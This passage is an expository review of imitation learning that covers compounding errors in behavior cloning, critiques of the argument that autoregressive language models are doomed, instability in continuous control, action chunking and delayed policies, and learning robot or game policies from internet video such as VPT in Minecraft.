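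### Does it happen in practice?

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much like Foster and colleagues', but with a clone that had only partial information. In simulations of a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid, the demonstrator had the exact state of the body, including velocities, while the clone had only the last three camera frames. As the horizon grew from 50 to 450 steps, the clone's shortfall rose strongly, even as a share of the total reward, while DAgger's rose less.

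Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of compounding than a shortage of demonstrations. The contrast with the Walker2d result suggests the same, but the comparison isn't controlled because the two experiments also differed in their tasks and loss functions (Song and colleagues used squared error). A direct test would change only the information the clone receives.

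They also found a way to make a demonstrator easier to copy. If two states look the same on camera, a clone can't respond differently to them, so it helps if the demonstrator acts similarly in both. In simulations with random disturbances to the robot's movements, demonstrators trained with stronger disturbances than the clone would face were sometimes better to imitate than those trained for the actual conditions. This method requires control over the demonstrator's training, so it is hard to see how it could apply to people in archived video.

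Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can create a demonstrator that the student can represent. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, used reinforcement learning to improve a model at arithmetic puzzles and math problems, then trained the original model to copy the improved one. Plain cloning matched the demonstrator, and training on the student's own attempts added nothing. When the demonstrations came from a much stronger model of a different family, or from ready-made solutions, the student fell well short. Zhang and colleagues proved that misspecification, where the student cannot represent the demonstrator, can cause such a gap even in a single-step task, so poor results from cloning are not always a sign of compounding.

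Mistakes by the demonstrator cause a separate problem, even when the class contains the right policy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a demonstrator who follows a good policy but slips with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to match the good policy without the slips. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs for a task of T steps is, in the worst case, proportional to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. With η = 1%, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and over 20,000 for 1,000 steps. It is roughly the inverse of the chance that a whole run contains no slips. If the learner can ask the same error-prone demonstrator what to do in states the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows no faster than a power of T.

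This matters for human data because people often make mistakes, but it applies only to a learner meant to outperform the people in its data. The earlier theorem for demonstrators who vary still covers a policy meant to reproduce human behavior, mistakes included.

### The argument that text generators are doomed

Language models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. In a well-known argument about compounding errors, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reasoned that if every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. His slide, quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, stated the condition that errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) calculates that with an error rate of 1%, a 100-token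 answer is right only 37% of the time.

The algebra is correct, but it relies on three doubtful assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. Miranda (2026) lists these assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*.

The slide's argument holds the error rate $e$ fixed while the number of steps $n$ grows, which amounts to assuming the conclusion. The chance that a run contains no mistakes is $(1-e)^n$, and Foster and colleagues bound this quantity. Under their assumptions, the chance of any mistake depends on the number of demonstrations and not on the length of the run, so the rate of first mistakes per step must be lower in a longer task. Misspecification could keep $e$ fixed, but someone would have to show that it does.

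The error rate also differs from token to token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest almost certain. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, the whole answer is right 82% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be right only 0.004% of the time.

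Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 1% per token while on track, and gets back on track with probability 20% per token once it has gone wrong. As the text gets longer, the share of time it spends off track levels off at about 5%. Miranda suggests fitting such a two-state model to real systems, especially those that check their work with a proof checker and try again, but reports no measurements. Recovery helps if only the final answer matters, but not if every token must be right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still makes a more technical version of the compounding-error argument, deriving a decline in quality with length from the explicit assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

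Errors can also depend on one another in a way that makes results worse than the formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models keep a running total, looking up a number and adding it at each turn. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best in the first experiment had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors. This resembles the feedback that makes a cloned driver fail. Larger models were no less affected, but models trained to reason before answering were not affected. One of these, a version of GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

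Sinha and colleagues also point out that an improvement that looks small on a short test can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model with a constant error rate e has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/e steps without a mistake. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% extends that length from 69 steps to 693.

### Once the clone has left the data

Foster and colleagues' theorem compares a clone with its demonstrator in one environment, with the same distribution of starting states, the same dynamics and the same number of steps as in the recordings. The squared Hellinger distance between them is at least as large as the probability that the clone produces a run the demonstrator never would. With a million policies, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 demonstrations, that probability is at most 3.7%. The limit also holds for demonstrators whose behavior varies, provided that the class contains their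 policy.

The theorem doesn't restrict what happens in those 3.7% of runs, because the proof allows for the maximum loss R after the first disagreement. A clone that steers gently back to the road has the same guarantee as one that accelerates into a barrier, if both leave the demonstrator's path equally rarely. In a fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day, up to 370 could be drives that no demonstrator would produce.

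If the car moves to an icy road or a city with unfamiliar signs, even the 3.7% no longer applies. The demonstrator would have driven differently there, and the recordings don't show how. The same is true if a policy trained on one-minute clips runs for an hour, since the later minutes may contain states that no clip reached. Continuous actions are a separate problem, because a clone almost never reproduces a steering angle exactly, so it differs slightly from the demonstrator from the first step.

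## Why errors can grow exponentially in continuous control

In a game with four buttons, a clone can press exactly the button the demonstrator would have pressed. With steering angles and joint torques, it can usually only come close. The earlier bounds count any mismatch as a mistake, so if a driver turns the wheel by 3.2 degrees and the clone turns it by 3.1998, the clone has made a mistake even though it did very well.

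Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate the difficulty with a small learning problem. A learner that sees n noise-free points on an unknown curve of limited steepness can predict the curve's height at a new point to within about 1/n. But the prediction is almost never exactly right, so the all-or-nothing error stays at 1 no matter how many points the learner sees. With ε = 1, the quadratic bound T²ε gives no information. The theorem of Foster and colleagues also fails here, because it requires a clone that exactly reproduces most of the demonstrator's runs. Rounding every action to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible, but each action would then contain a rounding error.

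With continuous actions, then, everything depends on how large the errors are and whether they shrink or grow afterwards.

### Stable and unstable systems

Let $x_t$ be a machine's distance from where it should be at step t, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the action. Without any action, each step multiplies the deviation by λ. If λ = 1.1, as for a broom balanced on a palm, a deviation of 1 mm grows about 117-fold in 50 steps, to almost 12 cm. If λ = 0.9, as for a swing that friction slows down, it shrinks to about 0.005 mm.

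A clone adds a new error at every step, and the existing deviation is multiplied by λ. If each new error is 1 mm in the same direction, the total deviation after 50 steps is about 1.16 meters with λ = 1.1. With λ = 0.9, it never exceeds 1 cm, no matter how long the run lasts.

Control engineers call the system with λ = 0.9 *stable*. For systems with many dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues use a demanding version of the idea. Take two runs of the same system, with different starting states and different actions. The system is stable if there are constants B ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that, for any two such runs,

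$$\lVert s_{t+1} - s'_{t+1} \rVert \;\le\; B\lambda^{t}\,\lVert s_1 - s'_1 \rVert + B\sum_{j=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-j}\,\lVert a_j - a'_j \rVert .$$

A system is stable if the effect of any difference in the starting state or in an action fades exponentially. It is *open-loop stable* if this holds when the actions don't respond to the state, and *closed-loop stable* if it holds while a particular policy is in control. A broom balanced on a palm is open-loop unstable, but closed-loop stable when a good juggler controls it.

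### Copying a good controller of a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that cloning can fail badly even when the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control.

Their main theorem covers what they call simple policies. A simple policy's action depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, without sudden jumps or bends. The policy is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise in every state. An ordinary network trained with squared error typically fits this description.

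Let $r_n$ be the error that remains in a clone's actions after training on n recordings, measured on the demonstrator's states and added up over a run. There are families of tasks in which a learner can get this training error down to the order of $r_n$. Yet for any learner that returns a simple policy, the family contains a task on which the policy's expected extra cost is at least

$$c \cdot \min\left\{1.05^{\,T}\, r_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

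where c is a constant, and L and M limit how steeply the policy may respond and how sharply that response may bend. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 for 50 steps, 131 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. In a family where $r_n$ falls in proportion to 1/n, every 14 extra steps would require twice as many recordings to keep the first term the same.

The theorem applies to any method that learns from the recordings without interacting further with the system or the demonstrator. This includes methods far more elaborate than behavior cloning, and even methods that know the cost function.

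### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof relies on two systems that a learner can't tell apart. Both have a state with two coordinates, which we can call x and y, and both return to zero if left alone. In system 1, x would grow by 20% per step by itself, but y acts as a brake on it. In system 2, x flips its sign at every step and shrinks by 5%. (These numbers come from one setting of a parameter in the construction.)

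In the recordings from this part of the task, x is always zero, and the demonstrator responds to y in the same way in both systems. That response also cancels y's influence on x, so a clone that copies it faithfully removes the effect that limits growth in x.

How a deviation in x evolves then depends only on the clone's own response to x, a number k that cannot be learned from the recordings. Each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + k in system 1 and by −0.95 + k in system 2.

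| Response to x | k | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator of system 1 | −1.2 | 0 | −2.15 |
| Demonstrator of system 2 | 0.95 | 2.15 | 0 |
| No response | 0 | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| Best compromise | −0.125 | 1.075 | −1.075 |

A deviation dies out only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. This requires a k between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, and these ranges don't overlap. Each demonstrator's response is perfect in its own system but more than doubles the deviation at every step in the other. Even with the best compromise value of k, a deviation grows about 37-fold in 50 steps.

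The growth still needs some initial error in x, which comes from a different part of the task. Half of the runs start in a separate region, where the demonstrator's action follows a complicated curve that n recordings determine only to within about $r_n$. The clone's error there pushes x slightly away from zero, and this deviation then grows by the factors in the table. A clone could avoid the growth by not copying the response to y, but then it would make a large error in the recorded states. The cap in the theorem reflects this alternative.

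As in the LOOP example, mistakes here are easy to recover from, because either demonstrator would bring x back to zero in a single step. But the recordings contain no such correction.

A learner that knew which system it faced could pick a suitable k. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the real system is stable with the clone in control, the extra cost is at most B(2 + L)/(1 − λ) times the clone's total error on the demonstrator's states. With B = 1, L = 1 and λ = 0.9, that multiple is 30 for a task of any length. Checking this condition requires knowledge of the system that recordings alone may not supply.

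### Less simple policies and better-spread data

Giving up any one of the restrictions on simple policies is enough to escape this particular trap. The reason is easiest to see in a one-line system with an unknown sign,

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + a_t .$$

A smooth policy responds to small deviations with roughly $a_t = k x_t$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.1 + k$ or $-1.1 + k$, and one of these is always at least 1.1 in absolute value.

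A policy with memory can take one action and infer the sign from the result. It can also alternate between −1.1x and +1.1x, since one of them cancels the deviation exactly.

Randomness works too, if its size depends on the state. Suppose the policy chooses between −1.1x and +1.1x by coin flip at each step. Half the time x drops to zero and stays there, and otherwise it becomes 2.2 times as large. After ten steps, the chance that x is still nonzero is below one in 1,000. If the deviation starts at 0.001 and anything above 1 counts as 1, its expected size never exceeds about 0.002. Simchowitz and colleagues call this "Benevolent Gambler's Ruin", after the gambler who keeps betting everything until the money is gone.

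These are stylized tricks for one system, not practical ways to control a robot arm. Policies with state-dependent randomness don't avoid the problem in general either. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of these policies, the error grows exponentially or falls more slowly than the training error as data accumulates.

Better data is a more direct solution. If the demonstrator's states are spread out enough around the usual path, plain cloning with a smooth deterministic policy avoids exponential growth. The policy's error is then guaranteed to be at most a multiple of the training error, and that multiple grows only in proportion to T. This guarantee requires the demonstrator's control to be stable, but the system itself may be unstable. In the two-system example, a few recordings in which x wasn't zero would have shown how the demonstrator corrects it.

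Without such data, unstable systems are harder still. The lower bound is then of order $\min\{2^T r_n, 1\}$, so ten steps can multiply an error by 1,024. This bound applies to every learning method and every kind of policy, including random, jumpy and history-dependent ones. The tricks above fail because the system might be unstable in too many directions. For a 50-step task, the proof needs a state of at least 37 numbers, while the one-line system's state has only one.

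As with the cliff, these theorems don't say how common such tasks are.

### A test on the hard system

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of their stable construction. They trained each policy on 8,192 recorded runs, let it act for up to 32 steps from 80 starting points, and measured the largest deviation in the direction the demonstrator always keeps at zero.

The deviation grew quickly under a plain clone trained with squared error, and it got worse during training even as the error on held-out recordings fell. A diffusion policy, which forms its actions out of random noise, did better. The test had only one way of doing the task to copy, so this advantage must have come from something other than the usual argument for diffusion policies, which is that they can represent several ways of doing a task.

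*Action chunking* helped further. A policy that uses it predicts several future actions at once and carries them out before its next observation. With chunks of four and eight actions, the diffusion policies deviated less than with one action at a time, and the deviation no longer grew exponentially.

Random actions did better than every learned policy. They caused larger deviations at first, but these didn't build up, because the system settles by itself if nothing keeps pushing it in the wrong direction. Random actions are useless for the rest of the task, but this result shows that the trouble comes from how the clone reacts to its own deviations.

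### What chunking and added noise can guarantee

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for policies that execute actions in chunks. If the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the demonstrator's run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrator's states. The constant doesn't depend on task length.

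A simplified calculation shows how carrying out several actions between observations can keep errors from growing. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step when the policy doesn't react to it, but each reaction can make it up to five times larger. A policy that reacts at every step may then lose control. If it carries out 16 actions between observations, the deviation first shrinks to 19% of its original size, so even a fivefold increase leaves it smaller than before. If a reaction could make the deviation 50 times larger, 38 actions would be enough. The number of actions needed grows only with the logarithm of the largest increase a reaction can cause.

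Action chunking works only if the policy carries out the whole chunk. If it predicts 16 actions but uses only the first, it still reacts at every step. The theorem also assumes that the predicted actions form a plan that would be stable in some model of the system, which need not be accurate.

Whether a robot is open-loop stable depends largely on what its actions are. In many robot arms, the policy chooses a target position and a fast built-in controller moves the arm toward it. Small differences between commands then fade, as the theorem requires. On a simulated assembly task called Tool Hang, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised success sharply, and that the number of actions executed mattered more than the number predicted. But on the running robot HalfCheetah, which has no such controller, chunking badly hurt performance.

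Even on a suitable arm, a single decay rate may be too simple a model of how errors change. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) points out that the growth or decay of an error can depend strongly on the state and the geometry of the task. An arm might need a very different chunk length when moving through open air than when pushing a peg into a hole, yet developers usually choose one length for the whole task.

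For systems that aren't open-loop stable, Zhang and colleagues change how the demonstrations are collected. As in DART, they add random noise to the demonstrator's actions but record the intended actions. They do this in half of the runs. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the demonstrator's control is stable, the deviation is at most on the order of T times the training error. The harsher theorem for unstable systems doesn't apply because it assumes demonstrations without added noise.

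Simple noise is enough because it affects the system through the actions, as the clone's errors do. Noise therefore pushes the machine furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections in those directions. The undisturbed runs matter because noise also shifts the average path. A policy trained only on noisy runs could keep a small error on the normal path, no matter how many runs were recorded.

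On HalfCheetah, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as DAgger and DART, even though Zhang and colleagues collected all the data at once and never ran the clone. Strong noise improved the policy when the recordings kept the demonstrator's intended actions, but ruined it when they kept the noisy ones. This is more encouraging than the DART experiments, in which noise worked poorly unless it matched the clone's errors. However, these demonstrators were trained policies, which can tolerate disturbances that might annoy a person, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the same noise in every direction may not suit very dexterous robots.

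### Acting on old observations

The theorem gives one sufficient reason for chunking to work, but it may not be the main reason chunking works on real robots. Two studies from August 2026 looked into this. The key comparison in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) is with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on the camera image from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so if chunking helped only by reducing the number of decisions, a delay should not help.

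Delayed policies succeeded much more often than chunking ones on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The table gives success rates in percent for the best chunk length or delay on each benchmark. The last three columns are individual tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

| Policy | Libero-90 | Square | Tool Hang | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action from the current image | 68.9 | 69.0 | 28.0 | 3.3 |
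| Action chunks | 89.2 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 12.6 |
| Fixed delay | 94.0 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 7.9 |
| Random delay | 93.6 | 82.4 | 71.8 | 12.1 |
| Several chunking policies combined | 94.1 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 41.5 |

Old images help partly because people don't react only to what is in front of them. When opening a drawer in Libero, the demonstrator reached the handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. Nothing in the image changes during the pause, so the current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. A delayed policy still receives images of the arm approaching and can time the pull from them. Across all 90 tasks, the image from ten steps (about half a second) earlier predicted the person's action better than the current image did.

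But pauses and similar habits can't fully explain why chunking helps. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a task's demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking improved success. On several tasks, the current image alone predicted the person's actions about as well as the image and the past together, yet chunking still helped considerably.

They attribute part of the remaining gain to reduced compounding error. The clone had drifted less k steps ago, so an image from then looks more like the recordings. For systems that don't amplify deviations on their own, they proved that the loss of a one-step policy can grow like $2^T$ over T steps. With a chunk or a delay of k steps, it grows at most like $(k+1)^{T/k}$ if the policy predicts the demonstrator's later actions equally well. For 100 steps and k = 20, this reduces the factor from about $10^{30}$ to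 about 4 million, though neither number is a realistic forecast for a robot. For arms that follow position commands, the same argument gives a smaller reduction, from $T^2$ to $T^2/k$.

Chunking has another benefit, seen in the Robomimic tasks, where a fixed delay performed much worse than chunking. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from the current image, from the previous one, and so on. Lazzati and colleagues compare this to an *ensemble*, a group of models whose combined predictions are usually better than those of a typical member. To test the idea, they ran a chunking policy with a random delay at every step, which uses all of these predictions without carrying out a chunk. This closed most of the gap between a fixed delay and chunking on Tool Hang and nearly all of it on Transport. On a real arm that handled a carrot, toast and sushi, random delays did at least as well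 as chunks, while a fixed delay generally did not. Combining several separately trained policies did better still.

All these experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunking, perhaps because people adjust their movements only a few times a second, so a single decision spans many consecutive actions.

### Testing the compounding explanation with corrections

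Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied the question by changing the demonstrator. They wrote a program that assembles a simulated table by picking up a leg and screwing it in, using only the two most recent frames, which the clone also receives. A second version of the program has human-like habits that depend on hidden information, such as pausing for a set length of time and repeatedly trying to line up the leg.

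The clone of the simple program succeeded most often when it looked again after every action. The clones of the program with habits and of a real person did best with chunks of actions of intermediate length. On three other tasks, clones of people again did best with chunks, while clones of demonstrators without hidden habits did best without chunks. When they failed, robots lined up the leg again and again without inserting it, or switched back and forth between two sensible movements, as one would expect from a policy that can't remember what it was doing.

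If chunking mainly limits compounding error, reducing that error another way should improve short chunks relative to long ones. Zeng and colleagues tested this with HG-DAgger on the table task, starting from 200 demonstrations. For each chunk length separately, they ran the policy, and a person marked the moment in each failed attempt when someone should have stepped in. They recorded the demonstrator's correction from that point and trained on it. They did this for three rounds of 40 corrections.

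The best chunk length did not noticeably change for clones of the program with habits, and shifted only slightly toward shorter chunks for clones of the simple program. Corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and problems with screwing in the leg. They did not stop the clones from lining up endlessly, because the corrections contained the same hidden habits as the original demonstrations. This is good evidence that the habits matter more than compounding on this task, but weaker evidence that compounding matters little, because three rounds of corrections may have left much of it in place.

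Varying the amount of data gave a clearer sign of compounding errors. Trained on only 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the simple program did best with chunks of four actions. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the best chunk length changed very little.

If missing memory is the problem, giving the policy more of the past should remove the need for chunks, and it did. With 16 to 20 frames of history, policies cloned from a person did best on the table task when they took a new observation after every one or two actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with habits, policies with long histories and short chunks reached 93.2%, compared with 90.6% for the best policy given two frames. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with eight frames and chunks of two actions succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for one with two frames and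 chunks of eight, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Where the explanations agree

Both 2026 studies conclude that an important reason chunking helps is that people's actions depend on the past, and that making fewer decisions does not fully explain the gain. Lazzati and colleagues also consider compounding a substantial part of the explanation, while Zeng and colleagues consider it secondary once there are a few hundred demonstrations.

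The amount of data may account for much of this disagreement. Libero has 50 demonstrations per task, and Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 on Tool Hang. Zeng and colleagues also found signs of compounding with datasets in this range. On Tool Hang, chunking helped even though the demonstrator was a program without memory and the clone saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering the demonstrations could also explain this result. The demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs could make its behavior look as if it depended on more than the current state.

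Differences in data may also explain why they disagree about memory. Lazzati and colleagues say that policies that use the full history usually perform very poorly. Like Mark and colleagues, they attribute this to the number of possible histories. Zeng and colleagues got good results from long histories, but mostly with 200 or more demonstrations, and on some tasks with a network designed to process recent and older frames separately. Even then, performance on both of their real-robot tasks fell when they extended the history from eight frames to twelve.

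## What changes when the demonstrations are videos

The studies so far used recordings that included the demonstrator's actions, and the policy usually acted through the same steering wheel, buttons or robot arm as the demonstrator. Internet video provides neither recorded actions nor shared controls, so it goes through several stages of processing before a policy can learn to imitate the behavior it shows. Each stage adds errors to those the policy would make anyway.

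### Wrong action labels

An inverse dynamics model can label some actions in a video easily. If a "K" appears in a document, the person probably pressed the K key. But copying a passage doesn't change the screen, so the evidence for it appears only later, when the person pastes. Both examples come from Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, which describes a system trained on screen recordings.

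Suppose the inverse model reports action $a'$ with probability $c(a' \mid a)$ when the person actually took action $a$. Even with unlimited video, cloning these labels doesn't lead to the demonstrator's policy. It leads to

$$\tilde\pi(a' \mid s) = \sum_a c(a' \mid a)\,\pi^*(a \mid s),$$

which is the demonstrator's policy with the labeling mistakes mixed in. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a clone that draws its actions from these probabilities adds about 5% of wrong actions of its own. At 20 actions per second, that is one mistake every second. A clone that always takes the most probable action avoids most of the random mistakes, but it also loses the natural variety in human behavior. Systematic mistakes survive either way. If the inverse model misses every quick tap of a key, more video only makes the clone more certain that people never tap it.

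One inverse model can serve many programs. For instance, open-world-agents trained *Generalist-IDM-1B* on 267 hours of labeled play in 29 PC games. Some videos don't need an inverse model, because players display a picture of their controller that lights up as they press buttons. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) read button presses from these pictures with 96% accuracy, and their joystick readings accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick position. The displays lag slightly behind the game, though, and players can reassign buttons, so the same press may mean "jump" in one video and "attack" in another.

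### Latent actions and moving backgrounds

Nothing in the basic training of a latent-action model separates what the person did from everything else that moved. The change between two frames is

$$o_{t+1} - o_t = q(a_t) + e_t,$$

where $q(a_t)$ is the part caused by the action and $e_t$ is the rest, such as passers-by, shadows and camera shake. The network $f$ has to rebuild the later frame from the earlier frame and the code $z_t$. If a pedestrian steps into view, that information can reach $f$ only through the code, so the lowest loss goes to a code that includes the pedestrian. For a simplified linear model with a sufficiently varied background, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved that every code with the lowest possible loss depends on the background of the later frame.

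A small code makes this worse when the background changes more than the agent does. Suppose the code is a single number, the action contributes a variance of 1 to the frame, and an unrelated background movement contributes 4. Storing the background leaves an error of 1, while storing the action leaves an error of 4. Training therefore stores the background and discards the action.

Lee and colleagues also tested an existing latent-action model on robot video. They used pairs of clips that showed two different robots making the same movement, with one of the robots added by computer. They computed a code from an earlier frame of one robot and a later frame of the other. When the model used this code to predict the first robot's next frame, it drew the second robot, because the code contained the later frame's appearance as well as the movement. The squared error was roughly five times the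 usual amount when measured against the first robot's true next frame, but only about one and a half times against the second's.

This matters for imitation because the policy must later predict the code from the current frame alone. *Segment to Focus* (2026) notes that when nothing else moves, the agent's actions are the most efficient explanation for the changes. When shadows and pedestrians also move, the policy has to predict them too, and the decoder may turn part of that prediction into a motor command.

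*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) points out that backgrounds are especially misleading when they move in step with the action. People tend to look toward a cup before they reach for it, so in head-camera video a code for "the view swings right" can predict "reach right" quite well. On a robot with a fixed camera, the same code is unrelated to reaching.

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that, in simulated control tasks with distracting backgrounds, using real action labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes improved the resulting policies' performance 4.2-fold on average. Lee and colleagues also got better codes by starting from image features that respond less to background changes. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) reports gains on six sets of real robot video from a compact representation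 that largely leaves out backgrounds and the robot's appearance.

Latent actions can be useful even when they are learned from messy video. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes a model that learned its codes entirely from natural videos that didn't all show the same kind of body. After a small controller learned to translate known commands into these codes, the model could plan robot manipulation and navigation almost as well as models trained on labeled data from those tasks. Training the controller still required known actions, but the codes evidently contained enough information about movement for planning.

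### What the camera leaves out

McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, that video lacks low-level information about force and the position of the body. Two people can appear to pick up an egg with identical movements when one is holding it safely and the other is about to crush it. Robot teams have to get the missing information from another source. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tracked 17 points on each hand but didn't try to infer how far a robot's gripper should open. They took that part of the action from robot data alone.

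The video also doesn't show what the player knew. A player may walk straight to a chest because they buried it in an earlier episode. A clone that copies this walk without the knowledge can develop the self-delusion described earlier.

Converting a hand's movement into a robot's adds further errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe several in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*. When a head-mounted camera turns right, a motionless hand appears to move left, so software has to reconstruct the camera's motion before it can recover the hand's. Objects hide fingers, and depth is ambiguous from a single camera. The estimated path must then suit a robot with different joints and fingers. Even when the path is within the robot's reach, the object can slip, because the video doesn't show friction or grip force. Some systems also paint a robot over the person's arms so that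 the training images show a robot, which can alter the object's appearance at the point of contact.

Third-person footage also needs a change of viewpoint. PLAI's *Mirror Learning* describes a video model that converts a view of another driver into what that driver would have seen. An inverse dynamics model then infers the driver's actions. The converted footage, with these inferred actions, was about half as effective for training as real first-person data. That is quite good for data that doesn't require access to the other car's camera, but the learners and demonstrators in the experiments had identical sensors and controls.

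The difference in bodies also affects recoverability, u, which measures how much a mistake worsens performance if the demonstrator takes over immediately. A person who feels a cup slipping can tighten one finger, but someone operating a two-fingered gripper may have no comparable move. Mistakes that are easy for the people in the video to correct can therefore be hard to correct on the robot, and the video doesn't show how much harder.

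### Shift before the first action and shift afterwards

In most of the earlier theory, the clone and the demonstrator start from the same distribution of states, but a clone trained on video often starts from a different one. Its first image may already show a metal gripper instead of a hand, seen from a different height.

A comparison with a person at the controls can separate this initial mismatch from the shift that the policy causes. Let $\epsilon_{\text{video}}$ be the policy's error on held-out video, $\epsilon_{\text{machine}}$ its error on frames recorded while a person operates the target machine, and $\epsilon_\pi$ its error on the states it reaches by itself. Then

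$$\epsilon_\pi = \epsilon_{\text{video}} + (\epsilon_{\text{machine}} - \epsilon_{\text{video}}) + (\epsilon_\pi - \epsilon_{\text{machine}}).$$

The first bracket measures the mismatch in images, bodies and controls, which exists whatever the policy does, and the second measures the further error from letting the policy act. If the errors were 2%, 6% and 30%, four percentage points would come from the mismatch and 24 from the policy's rollouts. The two can still interact, since an unfamiliar first image makes an early mistake more likely.

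Developers can reduce the initial mismatch by changing the machine to match the videos, though this wouldn't help a policy recover from a mistake it had already made. Baker and colleagues set the brightness in their version of Minecraft to a level common in online videos instead of the game's default. Standard Intelligence's training data contained no lag, so the company cut the delay between a screen capture and the resulting action to 11 milliseconds.

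### VPT in Minecraft

The best-documented early case is VPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 to play Minecraft. Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of video through web searches and kept about 70,000 after removing footage with other game modes, logos or the player's face. Paid players also recorded 1,962 hours of play with their keypresses and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model trained on these recordings predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The team used it to label the 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a policy on them by ordinary behavior cloning.

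Without further training, the policy could cut down trees, turn logs into planks, swim, hunt animals and take items from villages. It sometimes made a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. This was far beyond what a program could learn from scratch by trial and error with the same mouse and keyboard controls. But the policy made only 0.19 tables per hour, while the paid players made 5.44, and it got no further in the usual sequence of tools.

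Better labels would probably not have closed this gap. In a test on a smaller set of videos, the policy got better at crafting as the inverse model's training data grew from 10 to 100 hours, but hardly improved with more data. Past 100 hours, something other than the number of label errors seemed to limit the policy.

One problem was that early clones were often idle on more than 95% of frames, pressing nothing and leaving the mouse still. People do this on 35% of frames, for instance while they wait or fetch a glass of water. The clones' behavior looks much like that of the cars that stopped and never set off again. Baker and colleagues found that removing idle frames from the training data generally helped.

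Part of the idling came from how the policy chose its keys. Suppose people in some situation either move forward while attacking or move left while dropping an item, with equal probability. A policy that decides on each of the four keys separately gives each a probability of one half. It then presses none of them one time in 16, though the people never do. In one experiment, such a policy idled often even though its training data contained no idle frames. A policy that chose keys jointly idled much less.

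Loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual test of a cloned policy, was also a poor guide to how well the policy played. The loss kept falling on held-out internet video, but after seven passes through the training data it started rising on the paid players' recordings. The policy's play in the game did not get noticeably worse, so a larger initial mismatch with human data need not mean worse behavior. The rising loss may have come from differences in images or playing style.

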